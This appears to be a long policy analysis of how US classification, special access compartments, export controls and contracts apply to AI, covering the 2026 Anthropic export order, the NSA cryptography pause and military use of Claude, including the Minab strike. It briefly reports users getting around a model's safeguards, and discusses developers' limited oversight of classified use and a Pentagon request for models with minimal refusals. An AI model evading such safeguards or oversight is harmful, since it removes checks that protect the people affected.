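2. She completes a screening questionnaire, unless she has a current one from the past year, and gives details for every "yes" answer.
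3. Security staff check that she has a final clearance, that the government is continuously vetting her, and that her company's contract covers special access work. Program staff confirm her need-to-know.
4. A government official, the access approval authority, accepts or rejects her. An official who rejects her must record the reason, and the person who nominated her can try again with more justification.
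5. She signs an agreement to protect the program's information.
6. A member of the program briefs her on what it protects and how to protect it.

The last two steps are called the read-in. The engineer signs a promise to keep the program's secrets before she learns what they are in the briefing. Security staff keep her paperwork in the access database.

The access approval authority varies by program. For a Joint Force Integration program, the Air Force could give the decision to a fairly junior office. For a Strategic Enabler program, the decision would have to stay with the program's manager or a special access office. For LARKSPUR's Canadian vision researcher, it would normally go up to the deputy secretary of defense or the director of the Pentagon's special access office.

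Some programs also have a fixed number of billets, or places for people with access. The security officers and computer administrators who support the program fill billets, as do the engineers and analysts. Once every billet is full, another engineer must wait for someone to leave or for officials to raise the limit, even if everyone agrees that she is needed.

People with access to a compartment must keep meeting the conditions for that access. Every year they must confirm or update their questionnaire answers. They must report private foreign travel, normally 30 days ahead, and a visit to a foreign embassy in Washington counts as foreign travel. They may have to take a random polygraph test about spying, and security staff must immediately suspend the access of anyone who refuses.

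Her access ends when she no longer needs it, and usually also if an assignment takes her away for more than 180 days. At a debriefing, a security officer collects her program material, reminds her of the criminal penalties for disclosure, and tells her what she may put on her résumé. The agreement still binds her unless the government releases her in writing.

The access list names only people who can currently get program information, so it leaves out former members who still know the secret. If a program has 30 places and replaces seven people a year, 100 people will have learned the secret after ten years.

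### Narrowing access in an invented agency

The following numbers describe an invented intelligence agency with an invented AI system, TAMARACK, which recognizes people's voices in intercepted phone calls.

| Group | People | What they may learn about TAMARACK |
|---|---|---|
| Have a Top Secret clearance | 10,000 | Nothing |
| Are also eligible for SCI | 7,000 | Nothing yet |
| Have access to the control system for intercepted calls | 3,000 | The agency uses software to sort calls |
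| Are in the TAMARACK compartment | 200 | TAMARACK exists and recognizes voices |
| Are in its most restricted sub-compartment | 40 | Either how accurate it is or which phone networks it covers |
| Know its full capability | 7 | Both |

Each row is a subset of the row above. The seven people in the bottom row are about one in 1,400 of the agency's Top Secret holders.

Background checks do little of this narrowing. The agency has found 7,000 people trustworthy enough for SCI, but only seven of them know everything that TAMARACK can do. The steepest drop comes at the compartment, which admits one in fifteen of the people with access to the control system.

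The last row reflects need-to-know, which still applies inside the sub-compartment, rather than a formal tier. Of the sub-compartment's 40 members, 18 are engineers who know how accurately TAMARACK recognizes a voice. Another 15 work on collection and know which countries' phone networks supply the calls. The remaining seven know both, so only they can say whose calls the agency can identify and where.

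### Cleared but shut out

The head of the agency's language division has a TS/SCI clearance and supervises 300 people, two of whom work on TAMARACK. She isn't in the compartment, so they can't tell her what they are working on. She might therefore spend her budget on a commercial voice-recognition tool that is worse than the system they already use.

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) requires anyone joining one of its special access programs to have a need-to-know, hold the right clearance, meet the program's security conditions, and contribute to running or overseeing the program. Seniority isn't one of the criteria, so rank alone doesn't entitle an official to join. The policy also calls for limiting access to the minimum number of people necessary.

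Pentagon staff who want to discuss a special access program in a SCIF arrange it beforehand with the officer responsible for the SCIF, who can approve the meeting without joining it or learning what it is about. The Department of Defense also has a process for giving auditors, polygraph examiners and people who sweep rooms for bugs the information they need for their jobs with as little detailed briefing as possible.

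An AI safety specialist may be the hardest person to bring in. Suppose the invented agency employs one who has spent years testing voice-recognition models and knows that they often confuse brothers. If TAMARACK has this fault, analysts could attribute a call to the wrong man. The specialist could design a test for it in an afternoon. But she doesn't know that TAMARACK exists, so she can't offer to help, and the TAMARACK team may not invite her because they don't know about the fault.

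The team has ways around this. They could ask her about voice recognition in general without mentioning TAMARACK, although a very specific question might reveal the secret. They could also recruit their own safety specialist, but that would add one more person who could leak. At the Pentagon, she would have a better chance of joining a Joint Force Integration program, because the officials who approve access there consider whether a person could help related programs work together. They may not consider this for Strategic Enabler programs.

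Military commanders can also be unaware of a capability meant for them. Under the Department of Defense's instruction, special access information becomes relevant to a regional command's planners once the capability could have an effect in the field or officials expect it to within 36 months. The planners can then learn about it, but the commander needs separate approval to include it in a war plan. If an AI targeting system is five years from working, the commander who would use it may have no reason to know it exists.

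### Two teams in one building

Compartments can also hide programs from each other. For example, a Navy team and an Air Force team might work in the same secure building on separate unacknowledged programs, each training a model to tell real missile launchers from inflatable decoys. Because not everyone on the two teams has been admitted to both programs, the Pentagon's manual requires separate areas for them. The teams could share the building for years without learning that they are solving the same problem.

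Both teams might pay for the same training images. Worse, the Navy team might discover that a heated decoy fools its model but not know whom to warn, and the Air Force might deploy a model with the same fault.

Officials above the two teams are supposed to prevent this. The Pentagon officials who oversee special access programs must make sure the programs don't duplicate one another, and the working group is meant to put similar information into the same program. A few people have access to every Pentagon program because of their positions. The intelligence agencies have a similar review group, which also looks for overlap between their programs and those elsewhere in government.

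These safeguards depend on a few people recognizing a technical similarity. That may be easy for two radar systems with the same purpose. It is probably harder for AI, where a model for spotting decoys and a model for checking satellite photos could share a fault because both were built from the same commercial model, and neither program's description has to mention that model.

Searching for the other team may not help either. Intelligence in compartments is supposed to be discoverable, so a cleared person can find out that it exists and ask for it. But the director of national intelligence and the principal deputy can exempt a program from this rule, such as when a search result would itself expose a source. They can also keep a program, or the names of the people in it, out of Scattered Castles. They must review these exemptions every year.

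### What is public about AI in compartments

The Pentagon's published rules make it likely that officials at least consider special access for some AI work. The working group reviews emerging technologies for possible protection, and the under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for identifying cutting-edge projects that need it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directives* includes a directive on artificial intelligence, ICD 505. Neither the Pentagon's rules nor the existence of this directive shows that a particular AI system is in a compartment.

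Press reports confirm that the military uses frontier AI for classified work. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was about to switch that work to other suppliers, and that officials had described early deployments of models tuned for military use. But "classified" could mean a Secret network with thousands of users, so the word doesn't indicate whether any of the work took place inside a special access program.

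Official silence is also hard to interpret. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency plays a key role in the government's voluntary testing of new AI models, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The names could be in a compartment or classified in the ordinary way, or the agency could have promised the companies confidentiality.

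Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have asked the Pentagon to publish more about its frontier AI office, which shared more with the public before President Trump ordered a rebrand. More openness could show what the office does in general and which projects it acknowledges, but it would not reveal unacknowledged programs, because officials are not allowed to confirm that they exist. The public record could therefore fail to show whether the military has any AI systems in such programs, or how many.

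## Can the government classify AI built by a private company?

Under Executive Order 13526, information can be classified only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. Research that an AI company pays for itself and does on its own computers normally meets none of these conditions, so officials can't classify the resulting model even if they think it is very dangerous.

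The order defines "control" as the power of the agency that originated information to regulate access to it. A private company's discovery doesn't originate with an agency, so regulating the company's business doesn't give the government control of the discovery. The contractor rules in Part 117 of Title 32 apply the same principle to companies that already do classified work. If such a company develops something on its own, the government can classify the work only if it incorporates classified information that the company already had, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it, for example by buying it.

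The order bans classifying basic scientific research that has no clear link to national security. This ban mainly protects government-funded scientists, since the ownership rule already covers most of the others. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, from 1985, set a similar policy for federally funded basic research, under which agencies should leave the results unrestricted unless they classify them. Neither rule would give much protection to a researcher who finds a weakness in encryption, because the link to national security is obvious.

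### One finding in four settings

Suppose a fictional company, Alder, learns that its newest model, JUNIPER, can take over a type of pump controller used in both city waterworks and Navy ships. In the last row of the table, JUNIPER instead breaks a safety lock inside a nuclear warhead.

| Where the finding comes from | Can the government keep it secret? | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's own laboratory | Not by classifying it | None under the executive order |
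| A Navy contract | Yes, if it passes the damage test | Alder produced it for the government |
| A joint test on Navy systems | Yes, if it passes the damage test | The government helped produce it |
| Work touching nuclear weapons design | Yes, from the moment it exists | Atomic Energy Act |

In the first setting, Alder can publish the finding, sell it or keep it as a trade secret. If Alder warns the Navy, the Navy can classify what it adds, such as a list of the ships that carry the controller, but Alder's own copy of the finding remains unclassified. The Navy can ask Alder to keep quiet until the ships are fixed, and Alder can refuse.

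Under a Navy contract, Alder would produce the finding for the government. If the contract's classification guide covers weaknesses in ship systems, Alder's engineers must mark the finding as classified from the first draft. JUNIPER would normally stay unclassified, because Alder built it before the contract and with its own money. But if the Navy paid Alder to train a version on Secret maintenance records, the new weights might reveal some of their contents, and the Navy would probably classify the weights too.

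In a joint test, Alder's staff bring JUNIPER to a Navy facility and run it against a copy of a ship's network. Something like this may have happened with Anthropic's AI model Mythos. The law firm HSF Kramer cites a June 2026 report that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. The government could classify a weakness in its own systems no matter who built the model that found it.

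A joint test can leave some of a company's employees unable to discuss a flaw that their colleagues are free to publish. Suppose two Alder employees with clearances attend the test and learn that the controller is vulnerable, a fact the Navy classifies as Secret. A month later, a colleague who knows nothing about the test buys the same controller online and finds the same flaw. She can publish it because her work has no connection to the government, but the two who attended can't publish it or explain to her why they would rather she didn't.

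In the fourth setting, JUNIPER uses only published physics and engineering papers to work out how the warhead's lock could fail. Nobody at Alder has a clearance or a government contract, but federal law makes the answer secret as soon as JUNIPER produces it.

### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a category called Restricted Data. It covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Restricted Data differs from other classified information mainly in being "born secret". It is secret whoever produces it and however they do so, without an official having to classify it.

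A person who shares Restricted Data can go to prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives a user instructions for a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them entirely from public sources.

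What counts as Restricted Data may depend on how a company releases its model. If the company keeps the weights to itself, it can filter what the model tells users, so perhaps only the forbidden answers are Restricted Data. If it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the filters, so the weights themselves might be born secret, and the company couldn't take them back. No court has decided whether a model's weights can be Restricted Data, and it isn't clear how anyone would identify which weights hold the nuclear information.

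AI companies are supposed to avoid releasing a model that can reveal nuclear secrets, but they can't check its answers against a list of the secrets because the list is classified. Anthropic has dealt with this by having the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear warheads, help test its models. Zhang and Henderson worry that informal arrangements like this won't work for smaller developers, and want the government to publish clear thresholds. They also point out that a company's public warnings about nuclear risk could be used against it as evidence that it had reason to expect harm.

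### Secrecy orders, export controls and contracts

The government has other ways to restrict information it can't classify. The closest to classification is the secrecy order. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defense agency can have the patent office withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention, even if the government has no stake in it. An order lasts a year, but officials can renew it. The inventor can seek compensation, and anyone who knowingly violates the order risks up to two years in prison. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

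In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, obtained secrecy orders on two inventions by private cryptographers. One was a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin. The NSA gave up both orders within months, after the inventors protested publicly. An AI company can easily avoid the law because it applies only to inventions in patent applications. If Alder never tries to patent its method for breaking pump controllers, the patent office can't order the method kept secret.

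Export controls reach much further. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends a technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national in the United States. The department doesn't need to own the technology or show that its disclosure could damage national security. However, export rules generally exempt published information and basic research that scientists intend to publish, so they wouldn't normally stop Alder from posting a paper online. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

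Finally, a company can agree to keep something secret. A standard Pentagon clause forbids contractors from releasing even unclassified information about their work without permission, with an exception for basic research. An agency that tests a company's model can ask for similar promises. A company that breaks such a promise usually risks losing its contract and being sued, rather than criminal penalties. The risk of losing the contract might be enough to deter an AI company that depends on government business.

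### Would classifying AI research be constitutional?

Congress could try to close the gap by letting officials classify private AI research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment protects academic AI research, and probably commercial research too, although perhaps less strongly. If so, forbidding a researcher to publish would be a prior restraint, which means blocking speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward.

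Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Under the test Mark and Scher apply, the government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. The wording resembles Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under this test, a court might block publication of a working method for breaking into banks, but probably not a paper on how to train models more cheaply, even if someone could eventually use it to build a dangerous model.

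The best precedent for the government is *United States v. Progressive*. In 1979, the journalist Howard Morland used public sources and interviews to write an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the danger came from putting together concepts that nobody had publicly combined before, and the judge reluctantly issued a preliminary injunction against publication. Zhang and Henderson see an obvious parallel with language models, which are good at combining scattered public facts.

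But the precedent is weak. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, because the government dropped the case that September after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information. The magazine then published the article. The judge had also relied on a law that Congress wrote specifically for nuclear information, and no comparable law exists for AI.

The best-known precedent on the other side, *Bernstein*, also has weaknesses. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition and required a license. A federal district court held that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. A panel of appeals judges agreed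 in 1999, but the full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the rehearing never happened. As Mark and Scher note, *Bernstein* doesn't bind other courts.

The free-speech argument is stronger for a paper about a model than for the model itself. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, because people don't read weights to learn what someone thinks. A law requiring government approval before a company releases a powerful model would therefore be easier to defend than one barring its scientists from publishing. The argument is also weaker for people who have signed secrecy agreements, which courts generally let the government enforce.

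### A law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act

Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as the natural model for a law that classifies AI research. Congress would authorize particular agencies to classify certain kinds of research, including work done outside government, and publishing that research would carry penalties like those for disclosing other classified information. They argue that agencies couldn't do this on their own, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorize policies of great economic and political importance.

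The argument for such a law is that a private lab may publish a catastrophic discovery before any official learns of it. Mark and Scher point to the physicists who began withholding nuclear research before the government required it. In 1940, American researchers did not publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Keeping the American result secret may have delayed the German program by years.

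Mark and Scher also note that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group is known to have any, though they acknowledge that secrecy's contribution may be indirect. The scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium probably explains more than secrecy does. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon from public information, and according to Zhang and Henderson the government classified the design. But Phillips couldn't build it without the material. Advanced AI chips are also scarce, but a company that learns a better way to train models can use it on chips it already has.

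The secret would also be much harder to define. Most physicists can tell whether they are designing a warhead, but an AI researcher who improves a model's reasoning may be making it better at medicine, cryptography and hacking at once. A narrow law would miss many dangerous discoveries, while a broad one could make much of computer science secret and would be more likely to fail in court. Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct the secrets, and they suggest focusing more on what people do with them.

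### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the government restricted two privately built AI models without classifying them. Anthropic had decided that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly and had given it only to the government and a few dozen technology and security companies. It then made a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards against uses such as hacking. HSF Kramer describes in detail what followed.

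On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government reviews of new models and a classified benchmark for deciding which ones qualify. A review can last up to 30 days, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. However, within days of Fable 5's public release, there were reports that users could get around its safeguards.

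On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were American, so it turned off both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let it restore Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted users, and on June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models. In the meantime, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about users' citizenship.

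The order had legal force. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a company that willfully violates export controls can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and individuals can face up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted most decisions under that law from the usual rules for challenging agencies in court. HSF Kramer connects the episode with the Commerce Department's growing use of "is informed" letters, in which it tells a single company that it needs a license for a particular product. The department can send one without first writing an industry-wide rule.

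Whether the order was lawful is less certain. The government had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models, and HSF Kramer cites a *Politico* report that the restrictions might be illegal. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued the government. Anthropic negotiated instead, and the controls ended within three weeks.

The order was an export control, which restricts access by nationality, and it didn't make any information secret. An American with no clearance could lawfully use Fable 5, but a British intelligence officer couldn't. In practice neither could, because Anthropic had turned it off. Commerce therefore stopped the public from using a private model in 90 minutes, which no classification official had the power to do.

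### The 2026 pause in cryptography research

In July 2026, Anthropic was still publishing weaknesses that its models found in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described two attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. By then, according to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

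The NSA then asked the companies to pause, the *New York Times* reported on December 3. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, added that Google had paused as well. Reuters' two anonymous sources said that Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

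VandeHei, however, found it unclear whether all the companies had complied, and Anthropic evidently didn't stop publishing about cryptography altogether. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards on November 30, and independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. Two days later, the NSA urged organizations to upgrade their encryption immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and cryptocurrency prices plunged.

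In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

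The companies mentioned no order, classification or pause in their statement. They even cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The statement is consistent with a voluntary arrangement, but the companies might have published the same one if officials had classified part of the work, since they couldn't have described that part.

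According to Caputo and colleagues, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, responded that the companies had committed in the "White House Accord" to act responsibly. This suggests that the government was relying at least partly on the companies' promises. On December 8 the NSA denied that it was slowing down technology. It told Lotz that it was helping the labs defend themselves against foreign spies (*NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency didn't say whether it had asked for a pause.

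### Could the NSA have forced them to stop?

There is no publicly known legal basis for a compulsory pause. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) called the NSA's action a directive but found its legal authority unclear, while Reuters' sources called it a request. The NSA has no general power to license private research. The joint statement implies that the companies found the weaknesses in their own labs with their own money. If so, the findings belong in the first row of the Alder table, and officials couldn't classify them under the executive order.

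The agency could classify its own assessment of what the companies told it. Officials could also classify future findings by the small team the agency reportedly wanted, if that team worked under a government contract or used classified NSA methods. Other researchers at the same company might then be unable to learn what the team had found.

Companies can have good reasons to accept a request that they could legally refuse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". The companies also didn't want China to steal a method for breaking the encryption that they themselves use. Anthropic had learned in June that the Commerce Department could give it 90 minutes to cut off its foreign users. Its lawyers would surely have remembered this, although nobody has reported that officials threatened to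 do it again.

The NSA has relied on voluntary cooperation from cryptographers before. In 1981, after the dispute over secrecy orders, a study group organized by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for review before publishing them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

The agency is now considering stricter rules. Reuters' sources said it had shown the companies a draft that would require people in the AI industry to have clearances for sensitive cryptography work and would give the NSA a first look at significant findings. The rules would also limit what commercial customers could learn about weaknesses in encryption. Reuters couldn't determine whether they would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) reports that the NSA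 didn't immediately answer further questions about the rules.

Because only U.S. citizens can get clearances, the rules could shut out many of the companies' own experts. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work. The pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one source, who said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, predicted that foreign companies would do the research instead.

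Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, adds that defenders need researchers to find weaknesses before attackers do. He cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 government plan for encryption to which agencies would hold the keys. The Clinton administration abandoned it after strong opposition and the discovery of a serious flaw. He also cites a later cryptographic standard that the NSA secretly tried to weaken. These cases are good reasons to distrust the NSA's advice about encryption, but they are weaker evidence against a short pause, which could give organizations time to upgrade before anyone publishes an attack.

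Without a new law, the NSA would need another way to make a clearance requirement binding. It could write the requirement into its contracts, but a company could avoid it by declining the contract. The Commerce Department could require licenses to share the research with foreign nationals, but an uncleared American could still do the work. If Congress passed a law requiring clearances for all such research, a scientist who wanted to publish could challenge it as a prior restraint, and a court might have to decide the question that *Progressive* and *Bernstein* left open.

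## Who can see how AI is used on classified networks?

A commercial AI model normally stays unclassified when the government installs it on a classified network, because the company didn't build it for the government. But users' questions and the model's answers may contain classified information. The developer may therefore know very little about how the military uses the model, even if it knows more than anyone about how the model works.

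### How a commercial model gets onto a classified network

An AI model used with classified information has to run on servers that the government has approved for it, so an analyst can't paste a Secret report into the public version of ChatGPT. The developer has to supply a copy of its model for those servers, and other companies often provide the servers and the software around the model. Anthropic's model Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military contracts, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026).

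The servers also need enough chips. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a *New York Times* report that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips to run the newest models for spy agencies. Some in the White House and Congress feared that the agencies were falling behind in using AI for top-secret work because of a chip shortage.

Once the model is running, the usual rules on clearances and need-to-know determine who may read a conversation with it. Details vary by contract, but on a Secret network those rules would normally work like this:

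| Person | May they read the questions and answers? |
|---|---|
| The analyst using the model | Yes |
| Her agency's security staff and system administrators | If their duties require it and the system keeps a log |
| Cleared staff of the company that runs the servers | Only if their job requires it |
| Cleared staff of the model's developer | Only if the contract gives them a role |
| The developer's other staff | No |

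German reports that secure systems often erase the questions and answers when a session ends. This keeps secrets out of later training, but it could also mean that nobody can check what the model told an analyst, unless the agency keeps its own log.

A developer can check its public service for misuse and recurring mistakes, but its uncleared staff cannot do this on a classified network. Suppose a model keeps confusing two Iranian towns with similar names. The engineer best able to fix the fault may have no clearance, so an analyst reporting it has to describe it without revealing which towns the military is interested in. The engineer may then be unable to reproduce the fault.

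### Impact Levels and the May 2026 agreements

The Pentagon rates cloud computing systems by Impact Level, which depends on how sensitive the information they hold may be.

| Impact Level | Most sensitive information allowed |
|---|---|
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information |
| IL6 | Secret |
| IL7 | Top Secret and other highly sensitive information |

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 a "semi-official term". Impact Levels describe computer systems and don't give anyone access to a compartment. A company could have its model on an IL7 network even if none of its employees is allowed to know how a particular program uses the model.

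On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified IL6 and IL7 networks "for lawful operational use". The Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available or how much it was paying. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that it was unclear which companies already had full authorization, and that the Pentagon didn't answer the outlet's questions.

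The announcement also said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, in its first five months. But GenAI.mil was for unclassified work at the time, so the figure doesn't measure how many people use AI on classified networks.

Even contract records can be hard to get. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept, a news site, sued to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the lawsuit also revealed the military wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". Refusals are one of the few safeguards that still work when the developer can't see the conversation, so when a model rarely refuses, safety depends more on the Pentagon's own supervision.

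### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Until early 2026, Claude was the only leading model approved for classified military systems. In January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the operation.

Anthropic called the question routine, but Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir saw it as a possible threat to their access. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, worried that a refusal or a safety guardrail could stop the software during the next operation and leave troops at risk.

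Anthropic also refused to drop two contract limits that barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". On February 27, President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's tools, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

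Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But in September, a federal appeals court upheld another designation, made under a different law. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

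A developer can't easily enforce limits like Anthropic's on a network it can't see. Anthropic had to ask a contractor whether the military had used Claude in a raid that was reported worldwide. It would have had little chance of noticing a less publicized violation.

### Claude, Maven and the Minab strike

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after Trump ordered the phase-out. In *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Olson (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command, which was running the American operation, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The military had built Claude so deeply into its systems that removing it would take months.

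Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract. The platform's AI tools, including Claude, propose targets, rank them by strategic importance and suggest weapons for each, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every minute and a half. People may have had longer than that to check each target, since many could work at once and planners may have chosen some targets before the war.

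One of the first day's strikes hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June, when discussing the military's use of Claude, that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said he thought the military had followed the company's principle that a human makes the final decision.

The Next Web objects that Amodei couldn't know whether the military had obeyed the principle if he didn't know how it had used the model. He may have been relying on what he knew of Maven's design or on what officials had told him. Even if a human approved the strike, that doesn't show how carefully they checked the target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, worries about people making more decisions instead of better ones.

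Public accounts of AI's role in the strike conflict:

- In March, the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*.
- US officials also told the *Times* that AI was unlikely to be to blame, according to Science Friday, a radio program.
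- In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who said that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. This is according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article.

These accounts could all be partly right. An AI tool might have repeated an outdated record that an analyst with more time would have caught. That tool might not have been Claude, since Maven uses several. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

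To find out whether Claude contributed to the strike, an investigator would need the records for that one target. They might show where the target's coordinates came from, what analysts asked Claude about it, what Claude answered and who approved the strike. Anthropic can't search the classified systems that would hold these records.

In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into a strike on a school in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still hadn't released them by November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, November 2026).

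### OpenAI's cleared engineers and researchers

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on the day Trump ordered the phase-out of Claude. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. To enforce these limits, the company said it would:

- run its models only in the cloud, and not on drones or other devices in the field;
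- keep control of its safety software, including classifiers, which are programs that check how people use a model;
- send engineers with clearances to work with the government, and keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop".

This could give OpenAI a much better view of how its AI is used than Anthropic had. A classifier can check a conversation on the classified network without sending it to anyone outside. If the classifier flags something, a cleared researcher might be able to look at it.

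OpenAI didn't say how many cleared researchers it would have, whether they could read every conversation or whom they could tell. If one of them saw analysts using the model to track Americans, she could raise it with cleared officials on the project, but she couldn't give the details to an uncleared executive at OpenAI. The company says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but the people who would make that decision might not be allowed to know what had happened. The number of flagged conversations might also be classified.

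The contract also allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes". It forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so its limits would still apply if the government later loosened those rules. The contract doesn't cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement.

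OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. The Pentagon's May announcement doesn't mention cleared safety researchers, so it doesn't show whether the other seven companies have any.

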